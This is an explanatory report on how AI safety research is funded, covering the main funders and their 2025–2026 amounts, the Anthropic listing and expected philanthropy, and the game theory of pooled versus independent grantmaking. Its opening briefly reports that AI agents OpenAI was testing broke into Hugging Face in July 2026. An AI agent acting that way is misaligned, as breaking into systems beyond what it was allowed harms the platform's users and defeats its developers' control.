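# Pooling and fast release of funding for AI safety research

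## Who pays for AI safety research, and how is the money divided?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of aims their developers never intended. Most of the money pays for researchers' salaries, computing time to train and study models, and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some of it keeps experts available for emergencies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.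 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

The big AI companies pay for their own safety teams from their general budgets. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers depend heavily on grants, which come from many funders with quite different practices.

### How grants work

A grant is money that a funder gives for an agreed purpose and does not expect back. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what in the field, includes examples of nearly every way to make a grant.

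In an application round, everyone applies by one deadline and the funder compares the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, more recently, for a second donor, closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. With rolling applications, there is no deadline and the funder considers each application as it arrives. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin works this way and asks for a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. A funder may also issue a request for proposals, which invites applications only on a named topic.

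Core funding supports a whole organisation, including costs such as rent and accounting, while a project grant pays for one piece of work. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million of core funding over three years. Before paying a grantee, the funder carries out due diligence by checking the grantee's identity, legal status, finances and conduct.

Donors can also combine their money before granting it. In a pooled fund, several donors pay in and one team or procedure decides the grants. The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish funder, runs one called Shared Horizons with money from more than a dozen donors. A joint call is looser. The funders issue a single invitation to apply, but each may keep control of its own money. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org issued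 one in 2026, worth up to $10 million, on safety in systems of many interacting AI agents. SFF and a newer platform, Lightcone Commons, use a third arrangement called the S-process, in which several evaluators state how they would spend any given budget and the funders decide how much weight each evaluator gets.

A donor-advised fund holds money at an earlier stage, before the donor has decided where it should go. The donor opens an account, transfers shares into it before the company goes public, and takes the tax deduction (Fortune, 2026). The donor cannot take the gift back, but nothing requires them to choose a recipient. This matters for AI safety because much of the wealth that might pay for it is now in the shares of AI companies.

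### The funders and their amounts

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund compiled them from public information and calls many of them best guesses, so the last column gives the basis for each.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: published grants of two funds. 2026: all catastrophic risks, not AI alone |
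| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly advice to large donors; 2026 is a target from a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 is an upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Plan stated in a job advertisement of August 2026 |
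| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 2026: main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Estimate and private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2026 is an estimate; three calls closed, no awards announced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Extrapolated from grants up to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | €50m promised over three to seven years |
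| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Extrapolated from donations up to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | 2026: what the old fund had left when it closed |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion. The second sum deserves little trust. More than half of it is Coefficient's $1 billion, which covers catastrophic risks of every kind, engineered pandemics among them. (A reader who goes to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) will find another figure of "over $1 billion", and that one is everything the organisation directed in 2025 across all its causes, global health and farm animals included.)

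Some dollars are also counted twice. The clearest case is the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million. The old fund had about $3.7 million when it closed and set aside roughly $2.8 million of that for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, so the same money is also in the Lightcone row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund with about one staff member, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund in 2025. Coefficient's core funding for BlueDot can be counted again as BlueDot's small grants. Manifund thinks such repeats do not change the overall picture much, and that seems right for the totals, since the known cases amount to a few million dollars. They matter more for counting funders, because the thirteen rows do not represent thirteen independent backers.

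The list also leaves out the companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government money. Outside the table, Manifund mentions several smaller or more unusual sources, such as Nvidia's promise of computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on AI agents, and the $7.08 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025. Any share calculated from the table is therefore a share of the listed grantmakers' funding only.

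### Many channels, few sources

On that basis, Coefficient Giving made about 72% of the listed grants by value in 2025, or $409 million of $566 million. That share may be a little high, because $85 million of the $409 million came from a fund that covers catastrophic risk in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million, which Manifund reports from a September 2026 post. Using that figure instead lowers the share only to 69%.

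In July 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests, the Observer reports. The full amount would be close to what all the funders in the table other than Coefficient gave together in 2025, about $157 million.

Coefficient's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money (about $10 billion, according to the Observer), and Coefficient researches and recommends the grants. Coefficient has also been recruiting other donors, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million from them in 2025. Nobody has published how much of that went to AI safety. Even if all of it did, the couple's money would still make up about a third of the listed total. If the other donors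 spread their giving across causes as Coefficient did overall, the couple's share would be closer to three fifths.

Moskovitz and Tallinn also fund grants made in the name of SFF or Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main round in 2026, the first that SFF had run for more than one funder. By mid-October, recommended grants totaled $29.03 million from Moskovitz and $34.10 million from Tallinn. Lightcone Commons' launch post in July 2026 listed $10 million from Tallinn, conditional on $10 million from others, and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. That round has since grown from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million, and the site no longer gives amounts for either man, so outsiders cannot tell who paid for the growth.

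Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons therefore draw mostly on two fortunes. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost money or interest, all three channels would shrink at once. But SFF's twelve part-time evaluators and Lightcone's fifteen do not take instructions from Coefficient's staff, so a project that Coefficient turned down can still get some of Moskovitz's money by persuading different people. The field's funding decisions are thus much more independent of one another than its sources of money are.

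Astralis and the GTR fund are exceptions. Astralis reports that no single donor dominates its pool, and it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The GTR fund draws on money from the German technology investor Jan Beckers. But Astralis expected to reach only about $100 million in 2026 and GTR perhaps $10 million, compared with Coefficient's $1 billion. Announced funding also doesn't always arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once advertised $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the promise had been removed from the fund's website and that the money had apparently never arrived.

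### What the division means for an applicant

Most of this money is not open to general applications. Manifund lists six of the thirteen funders as accepting them: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Together these six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total for all thirteen. Coefficient has open calls on particular subjects and one for founders of new organisations, but it usually finds grantees through its own research. Longview and Macroscopic mostly do the same, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work.

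That small end consists of many programmes, each with its own application form and eligibility rules. BlueDot's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. The way to guarantee a place in SFF's main round is to first win a speculation grant, an early award that any of about 40 people with their own budgets can make outside the round's timetable. Some programmes exclude whole groups. AI Forge, which two American government science agencies run, is for university teams in the United States. The company Mercor's $5 million fund requires applicants to be based in the United States or Britain and pays their institutions, so an unaffiliated researcher in Brazil is ineligible for both.

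Competition for the open money can be severe. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 projects, about $30,000 each on average. Many of the unsuccessful applicants presumably went on to apply for other grants.

Some funders have begun to share or reuse applications. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and it took over those still pending at the Long-Term Future Fund. An application for an SFF speculation grant also counts towards SFF's next round. These arrangements save applicants from retyping, but they don't change eligibility rules or include the largest funder.

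An established organisation meets the division differently, and FAR.AI is a good case. It is a nonprofit founded in 2022 that studies, among other things, how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) it announced its commitments for 2025 and named five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
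- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports

FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. It would also fund a technical governance team and fellowships for more than 20 people a year, and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

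One of the five supporters may have supplied most of the money. The announcement gives no breakdown, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the text of a September 2025 grant in which Coefficient, then still called Open Philanthropy, recommended $28,675,000 over three years. If this third-party copy is accurate and the total was close to $30 million, Coefficient supplied around 95% of it, though "over $30 million" could mean rather more. The sizes of grants elsewhere make such a large share believable. SFF's 88 grants in 2025 averaged about $390,000 and Schmidt's 27 projects about $370,000, while Coefficient's average was near $1.8 million.

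On these numbers, FAR.AI's other four supporters could not keep 30 researchers employed if Coefficient left, so its diverse funding gives it little protection, although FAR.AI presents it as a source of resilience and independence. Having five funders also takes administrative work. Each of the other four chooses grantees in its own way, and none can be relied on to be accepting applications when an organisation needs money. By November 2026 the AI Safety Fund appeared to be winding down, Schmidt had no call open on AI safety, and SFF's main round for the year was over.

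### The money expected from AI company shares

The number of sources may soon grow, because the founders and employees of AI companies hold very valuable shares and many of them intend to give a large part away. The figure quoted for this giving, about $40 billion a year, goes back to a May 2026 blog post by Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create some $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion" in his interview with Smith, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

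This projection covers American philanthropy as a whole, and most of the money will surely go to causes other than AI safety, though the headline of Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes it easy to read as safety funding. Berger put the projected amount at less than 10% of total US philanthropy. Nobody knows how much safety research would get, but a small share would be enough to transform the field, since 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, roughly what Coefficient's two funds granted in 2025. When Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger answered that they had "basically no idea".

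The projection assumed two listings, and one has happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing. In September, Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors because their interest fell short.

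Anthropic's listing did not release the charitable money, either. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates it into three channels. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns, and has announced no timetable for payouts. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, a period that ends in mid-May 2027. The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their personal holdings, $112 billion at the listing price. They face restrictions of up to a year, and Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable in its filing.

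At the listing price of $83, these channels come to about $248 billion, so one company alone accounts for two thirds of Ransohoff's estimate. Her total therefore looks less excessive than it did in May. Her assumed spending rate is less certain. No payout rule applies to shares given to donor-advised funds, and Fortune counts over $300 billion already in such accounts in the United States. About a quarter of that leaves each year, faster than the 10% in Ransohoff's model, but the average can hide many accounts that pay out nothing for years. The amount available also depends on the share price. Anthropic's stock closed its first day at $97.17 and was at $87.64 two trading days later, and a fall of that size takes billions off the value of every channel.

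The donors may prefer other causes. An early Anthropic commitment of $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, separate from the Public Benefit Fund, began with a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities for global poverty and wild animals are preparing for the same donors. Even donors who choose AI safety will have to decide whether money from an AI company's shares should pay for scrutiny of AI companies.

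Good Ventures is already spending faster, partly to build up projects that later donors could support, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The post argues for a similar surge in funding for AI work and warns that the future money is "far from guaranteed". Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the organisation's grantmakers encouraging grantees to come back with bigger plans. Those plans will need funding in 2027 and after, even if those donors have not arrived by then.

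## What does pooling solve, and what can it make worse?

When an organisation needs money from several donors to grow, each donor's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Pooling the money removes much of that guesswork and reduces repeated paperwork. It also changes which projects get funded, and whether that is an improvement depends on how the pool makes decisions. Donors have a stronger case for sharing money and information than for making joint decisions about which projects to fund.

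### Waiting for the other funder

Suppose two funders want the same project to happen. Each values it at 10 and it costs 6, so either would be willing to pay for it alone. If both offer, they pay 3 each. The table gives the first funder's gain, which is the project's value minus whatever that funder pays.

| | Second funder offers | Second funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| First funder offers | 7 | 4 |
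| First funder waits | 10 | 0 |

The first funder does better by waiting if the second is sure to offer, and by offering if the second is sure to wait. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither funder can gain by changing only its own. In two of the equilibria here, one funder pays everything and the other pays nothing, and each would rather be the one who pays nothing. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each offers with some probability p.

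A funder will choose at random between offering and waiting only if both are worth the same on average. If p is the chance that the other funder offers, offering is worth 7p + 4(1 − p) and waiting is worth 10p. Setting the two equal gives 4 = 7p, so p = 4/7. The chance that both funders wait is then 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, or about 18%. When that happens, the project gets nothing, although both funders wanted it and either could have funded it alone.

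*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) solves this game for groups of any size. If everyone who offers must pay the full cost, each of the two funders offers with probability 2/5 and the project fails 36% of the time. Splitting the bill roughly halves that failure rate, but adding funders raises it again. With the same values and a shared bill, the paper's formula gives a failure rate of 26% for three funders and 32% for five, rising towards 39% in very large groups.

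These figures are not forecasts. When Weesie and Franzen tested the game on students in Berne with a mailed questionnaire, cost sharing made the students more willing to contribute, but the model's exact numbers fit the results poorly. Real funders can also call each other or try again next month, so delay would account for much of the loss, which is still serious for a research group with enough money for only three months of salaries.

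Funders can avoid this problem by making each pledge conditional on the other's. If each pledges 3 on condition that the other does too, and neither will pay more, a funder who withdraws loses the project. Each then gains 7 for certain, compared with an average of 5.7 in the mixed equilibrium. A pooled fund achieves the same result more crudely, because donors hand over their money before anyone chooses a project.

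### Funding displacement

Funding displacement occurs when one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same project. Donors often call this "funging", from "fungible". Much of the public argument about it comes from global health. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* is an early account. GiveWell evaluates charities, and at the time it advised Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) on which ones to support.

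In 2014 a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell wanted SCI to raise $6.3 million, but the donor wanted it to raise more. If GiveWell had subtracted the gift from what it asked others to give, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same total as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell settled on a target of $6.8 million, so half of the gift replaced money from other donors. It did this partly because donors stop sharing their plans if they expect their whole gift to replace other donations.

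The following year, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* compared three policies for a very large donor. Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, which would fund the charities fully but leave other donors no reason to give. It could match other people's gifts, which would let those people decide where its money went. Or it could commit to a fixed share. GiveWell chose the fixed share, with Good Ventures covering all of the $24.9 million in gaps that mattered most and roughly half of the wider set, about $44.4 million in total. The policy lasted a year, and from 2016 Good Ventures gave according to its own budget instead.

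In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali thought the fixed share was defensible because the large donor moves first and everyone else can see what is left. He also described a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of a gap, wait for other donors, and then fill half of the remainder. With a gap of $10 million and outside gifts of $x million, the charity gets 5 + x + (5 − x)/2 million dollars, so each outside dollar adds 50 cents.

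Even when a large donor pays only a fixed share of a funding gap, other donors' gifts can displace some of its money over time. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that unfilled gaps carry over, so a dollar given this year shrinks next year's gap by a dollar, and a large donor who pays half of that gap then gives 50 cents less. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that the whole approach treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* replied from Good Ventures' side that the other donors would probably have spent the freed money less well.

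So the argument depends on where displaced money goes, and in AI safety it may go somewhere useful. Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollars it recommends for Good Ventures. On that estimate, a donor who gives $1 million to a group that Good Ventures would have funded anyway loses between half and four fifths of the good that the money could have done. Coefficient recruits such donors, so it has a stake in the estimate. But *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, agrees on the main point. It says Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund, and complains that SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to this. Displacement does the most damage when it is unplanned, and a shared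 list of who intends to fund what would let donors plan for it.

### Repeated applications and checks

Suppose, for illustration, that an applicant needs 10 hours to write a proposal, and a funder needs 8 hours to check the applicant's record, references and legal status and 2 more to decide. Separate applications to five funders then take 5 × 20 = 100 hours. If the funders share one file, the applicant writes once, one person does the checks, and each funder spends 2 hours deciding, for a total of 28 hours.

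The shared file saves less time if the applicant can adapt old text. If every proposal after the first takes 4 hours, the separate applications take 76 hours and the shared file saves 48 hours, mostly for the funders.

If a pool asks all its members to read every proposal, it can easily use up the hours it saved. SFF had about 200 proposals in 2026. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, evaluators were told to glance at 150 to 200 of them in one hour and score each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per proposal. SFF replied that evaluators divided the deeper investigations among themselves and had to form opinions on only 50 proposals.

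Funders can share facts more easily than refusals. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a post by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, explains why reasons for a refusal stay private. Some rest on confidential information, writing them up takes time, and other funders can end up copying a published refusal without thinking. But keeping refusals private can mislead donors. Another manager at the fund met donors who had backed projects because they felt sure the fund would do so and they could act faster. In several cases, the fund had already turned those projects down.

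*Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* proposes one remedy, a trusted third party who knows about every refusal. A funder considering a project could ask this person, who would put them in touch with anyone who had turned it down. The second funder would then know about the refusal and could still disagree with it.

### When one approval is enough

Funders most need to know about earlier refusals when a project could do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any one person can launch an initiative alone. All of them want the common good, but each estimates the initiative's value with some random error. The initiative goes ahead if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high. This problem gets worse as the number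 of people who can act increases.

If each of N independent funders has probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten funders and p = 0.1, the chance that the project gets funded is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

A funder acting alone can correct for the unilateralist's curse by setting a higher bar. In a version of the model where true values average zero and both values and errors have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues find that each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. To set the bar, a funder has to know roughly how many others are considering the same project, and a new donor rarely does.

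How much the unilateralist's curse applies to AI safety grants is debatable. According to *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, funders usually refuse a project because its likely results don't justify the cost. Another funder who backs it mostly wastes their own money. The curse matters for projects that could damage other people's work, such as research presented as safety work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, or clumsy advocacy that turns officials against the whole field.

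A reader commenting on that post compared two imaginary batches of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing, so funding them all would produce a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all would produce a net loss of 1,000. The reader guessed that real projects look more like the first batch. That seems right for small research grants, but it is less obvious for public campaigns.

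Participants in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* disagreed about whether a shared database of applications would strengthen the curse. Some feared it would show every risky proposal to entrepreneurs willing to take large risks. Others replied that these donors were giving anyway and might choose better from a longer list, and that the big funders also overlook dangers.

### When everyone must agree

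Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the pool can reject too many good projects. If each of five members independently approves a good project with probability 0.7, all five approve it with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same curse in reverse, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) had already shown that an organisation accepts more bad projects if any one member can approve them, and rejects more good ones if every member must approve. Its formula for committees also covers the rules between these two extremes. The table applies the formula to five members who each approve a good project with probability 0.7 and a harmful one with probability 0.1.

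| Approvals needed out of five | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

A single decision-maker with the same judgement would fund 70% of the good projects and 10% of the harmful ones, so a majority of five does better on both counts. Requiring three approvals instead of two rejects another 13 of every 100 good projects and another 7 of every 100 harmful ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the stricter rule is better only when a harmful project does at least 1.8 times as much damage as a good project does good.

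All these figures assume that the members judge independently, but funders who read the same references and talk to the same experts do not. If ten funders always agreed, the harmful project would get money 10% of the time instead of 65%. If five members always agreed, the good project would pass under unanimity 70% of the time instead of 17%. Real funders fall somewhere between full agreement and independence. If members share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, the harmful project gets money 38% of the time and the good project passes 43% of the time.

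Correlated judgement therefore makes both failures rarer, but it also reduces the advantage of a majority vote over a single decision-maker. In the same half-and-half case, that advantage halves. A majority of five people then funds 5% of harmful projects and 77% of good ones, compared with 0.9% and 84% if they judged independently.

### What applicants and donors lose

Pooling tends to produce this kind of agreement because members see the same file and often one another's notes, so an error in the file reaches all of them. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggests recruiting grantmakers from different countries and academic backgrounds so that they at least have different blind spots.

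Unusual projects have the most to lose from pooling. Suppose each funder has only a 20% chance of recognizing a good project's merit. If the project applies to five independent funders, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one backer. If those five form a pool and decide by majority vote, its chance of funding is 6%, and a rejected applicant has nowhere else to apply.

Sometimes one funder backs a project that others refused. In the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, someone involved in the prediction-market company Manifold recalls that the start-up programme Y Combinator and another funder turned it down, but ACX Grants, a small grant programme, said yes. Such stories come from projects that survived, so they don't show how often projects rejected by other funders go on to succeed. The same post says that having few funders also makes people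 afraid to criticise them.

A pool is also a single point of failure. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Oliver Habryka described SFF's decision to stop speculation grants to advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had been expecting money from these grants, and he guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. His account deserves some caution because he was then planning Lightcone Commons, an alternative to SFF. SFF reports that its direct grantors approved over $8 million in speculation grants that April and May. Still, one fund's rule change affected all those groups at once, and five separate funders would be very unlikely to make the same change in the same month.

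### Which rule for which problem

Under majority voting, no single member of a pool can force a grant through or block it. In the five-agent model of Bostrom and colleagues, majority voting comes close to the best achievable result. Funders may still wait for each other unless they commit their money before the vote, and voting takes up everyone's time.

Delegating the decision to one manager takes the fewest hours, and donors no longer wait for one another because their money is already in the fund. It also removes the unilateralist's curse within the pool. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule, letting the tallest person decide, which still removes the group's bias towards acting. However, the pool then relies solely on the manager's judgement, and delegation does not prevent displacement between the pool and funders outside it.

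With opt-in cost sharing, as on Lightcone Commons, funders choose their own projects and split the cost where their choices overlap. This deals best with displacement, because each funder can see who else is paying. One of the platform's evaluators argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that charitable funders urgently need a shared place to coordinate where they can still choose their own projects. An unusual project needs only one keen backer there, so the arrangement offers no protection against the unilateralist's curse. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, confirms that no funder can block another's grant.

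Sharing the cost does not by itself stop funders from waiting for each other either, since the two-funder game had an 18% failure rate even though the funders shared the cost. Habryka told Chen that evaluators may rank an organisation low because they expect others to pay for it. He wants funders to decide last, after reading the evaluators' reasoning, so that they can spot such rankings.

In most AI safety research, a failed project mainly wastes money, so losing good but unusual projects looks like the greater danger. That favours opt-in cost sharing with a common file. Riskier proposals need an extra safeguard. One idea in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* is for a central team to screen out clearly bad projects and then let funders choose freely among the rest.

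Sah and Stiglitz analysed another combination, in which several units decide separately but each needs more than one internal approval. If five funders each require two independent reviewers to agree, at least one of them funds a good project 97% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time. With a single reviewer at each funder, the harmful project gets through 41% of the time. Adding the second review requires up to ten reviewers instead of five, and the calculation ignores the extra time it takes. The second review is well worth the effort for a national advocacy campaign, but hardly for a $20,000 research stipend.

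## How do pooled funds with their own managers work?

The simplest way to pool money is to hand it to managers who choose the grants. Donors then don't have to wait for one another, but they give up their say over individual grants, and what they learn afterwards depends largely on what the managers choose to report.

### From gift to grant

A fund needs a legal entity, usually a charity, to receive the gifts, sign the grant agreements and bear the legal risk. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for example, belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports people trying to do good as cost-effectively as possible.

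The managers then look for projects or wait for applications. *Grantmaking* describes the procedure at Longview Philanthropy, which finds most projects itself. Staff start from a long list of projects and pick the most promising. For each, they write down what they would need to know, such as what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are and why the project might fail. They then try to answer those questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions about the grant's effects. Longview recommends a project only if at least two team members think it exceptional. This resembles the two-reviewer rule that Sah and Stiglitz analysed, although colleagues working from the same file will make some of the same mistakes.

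Before paying, Longview reviews the grantee's governance, confirms its registration with the relevant regulator and asks about any major upcoming organisational changes. The grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions. Staff check in regularly, compare the results with their expectations and consider whether they would make the grant again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

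When Longview's staff recommend a grant to a philanthropist they advise, they write a report that includes the best case against it, and the philanthropist decides whether to fund it. The same work can also lead to a grant from one of Longview's own discretionary funds, in which case Longview decides. Donors who choose a fund don't have to read the reports, but they can't turn down individual grants.

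### What donors can still do

A donor's main choice is which fund to support. Each fund has a stated purpose, and a donor can pick one that covers only AI or one that also covers pandemics and nuclear weapons. A large donor may be able to negotiate narrower terms before giving. The usual remedy for a donor who is later dissatisfied is to stop giving, since charitable gifts, unlike investments, are not normally returned.

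That threat matters more in a pool with a few large donors than in one with many small ones. If one of a dozen large donors leaves, the manager can lose a large part of the budget. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, so losing a typical donor would have made little difference.

The closure of the LTFF shows how little say donors have over money they have already given. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers wrote that they had a duty to spend the remaining money within the fund's purpose and as effectively as they could. They decided how to divide it, and about a quarter went to a successor fund under a new manager whom the donors had not chosen.

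Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages charitable giving, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund that passes donors' money on to other funds. Since 2023 it had relied on two, the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Both are now closing. Giving What We Can will hold some or all of the money it receives from October 2026 until it has evaluated replacements in early 2027.

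### How the funds compare

The table draws mainly on Manifund's profiles and the funds' own pages. Its money column mixes sums raised with sums granted because the funds report different figures.

| Fund | Money | Staff | Applications | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Over $30m raised since September 2023 | About 1 | No open application | 46 grants on Manifund |
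| Astralis Foundation (Shared Horizons) | Over $30m raised and granted in its first 18 months | 12 for the whole foundation | No unsolicited requests | Some grantees, no totals on its site |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | $20m raised and $11.1m paid in nine months | Shares Longview's AI team of 10 | Mostly staff research | Totals; full report only for large prospective donors |
| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (closing) | Over $3.5m granted since August 2022 | Shares Longview's staff | Mostly staff research | Public grant reports |
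| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Just under $35m granted since 2017 | Mostly part-time managers | Open, no deadline | Grants database; written reports up to March 2024 |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $0.9m to start | 1 full-time | Open, no deadline | No grants listed by 1 November 2026 |

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is nearly a one-person operation. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has since made more than 150 grants, nearly one a week. A March 2025 draft on a Manifold Markets site describes the fund's donors as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year, but the draft has since been marked as very out of date. Zhang approaches some projects himself, and others approach him.

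Outsiders can see only a small part of the fund's grantmaking. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists 46 projects that have received a total of $4.6 million. That is less than a third of the fund's grants and at most about 15% of the money it has raised. In a separate database, Manifund puts the fund's total giving at $47 million, but it can itemise only 9% of that and estimates most of the rest in lump sums. Outsiders would therefore have to judge Zhang's record from a small sample, and the grants that go through a public platform may not be typical.

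Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* lists Zhang as also making speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's AI safety programme. These three funders are therefore a little less independent of one another than they appear.

Astralis makes fewer and larger grants. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to just over 15 grantees, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. The average was around $2 million, roughly ten times what the Tactical Opportunities Fund's totals imply for its own grants. The foundation has six board members, so its staff have at least formal oversight. The grant totals come from a job advertisement, which also mentions more than $60 million "mobilized" in 2026. That figure may include grants that donors made directly on Astralis's advice, so outsiders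 can't tell how much went through Shared Horizons itself.

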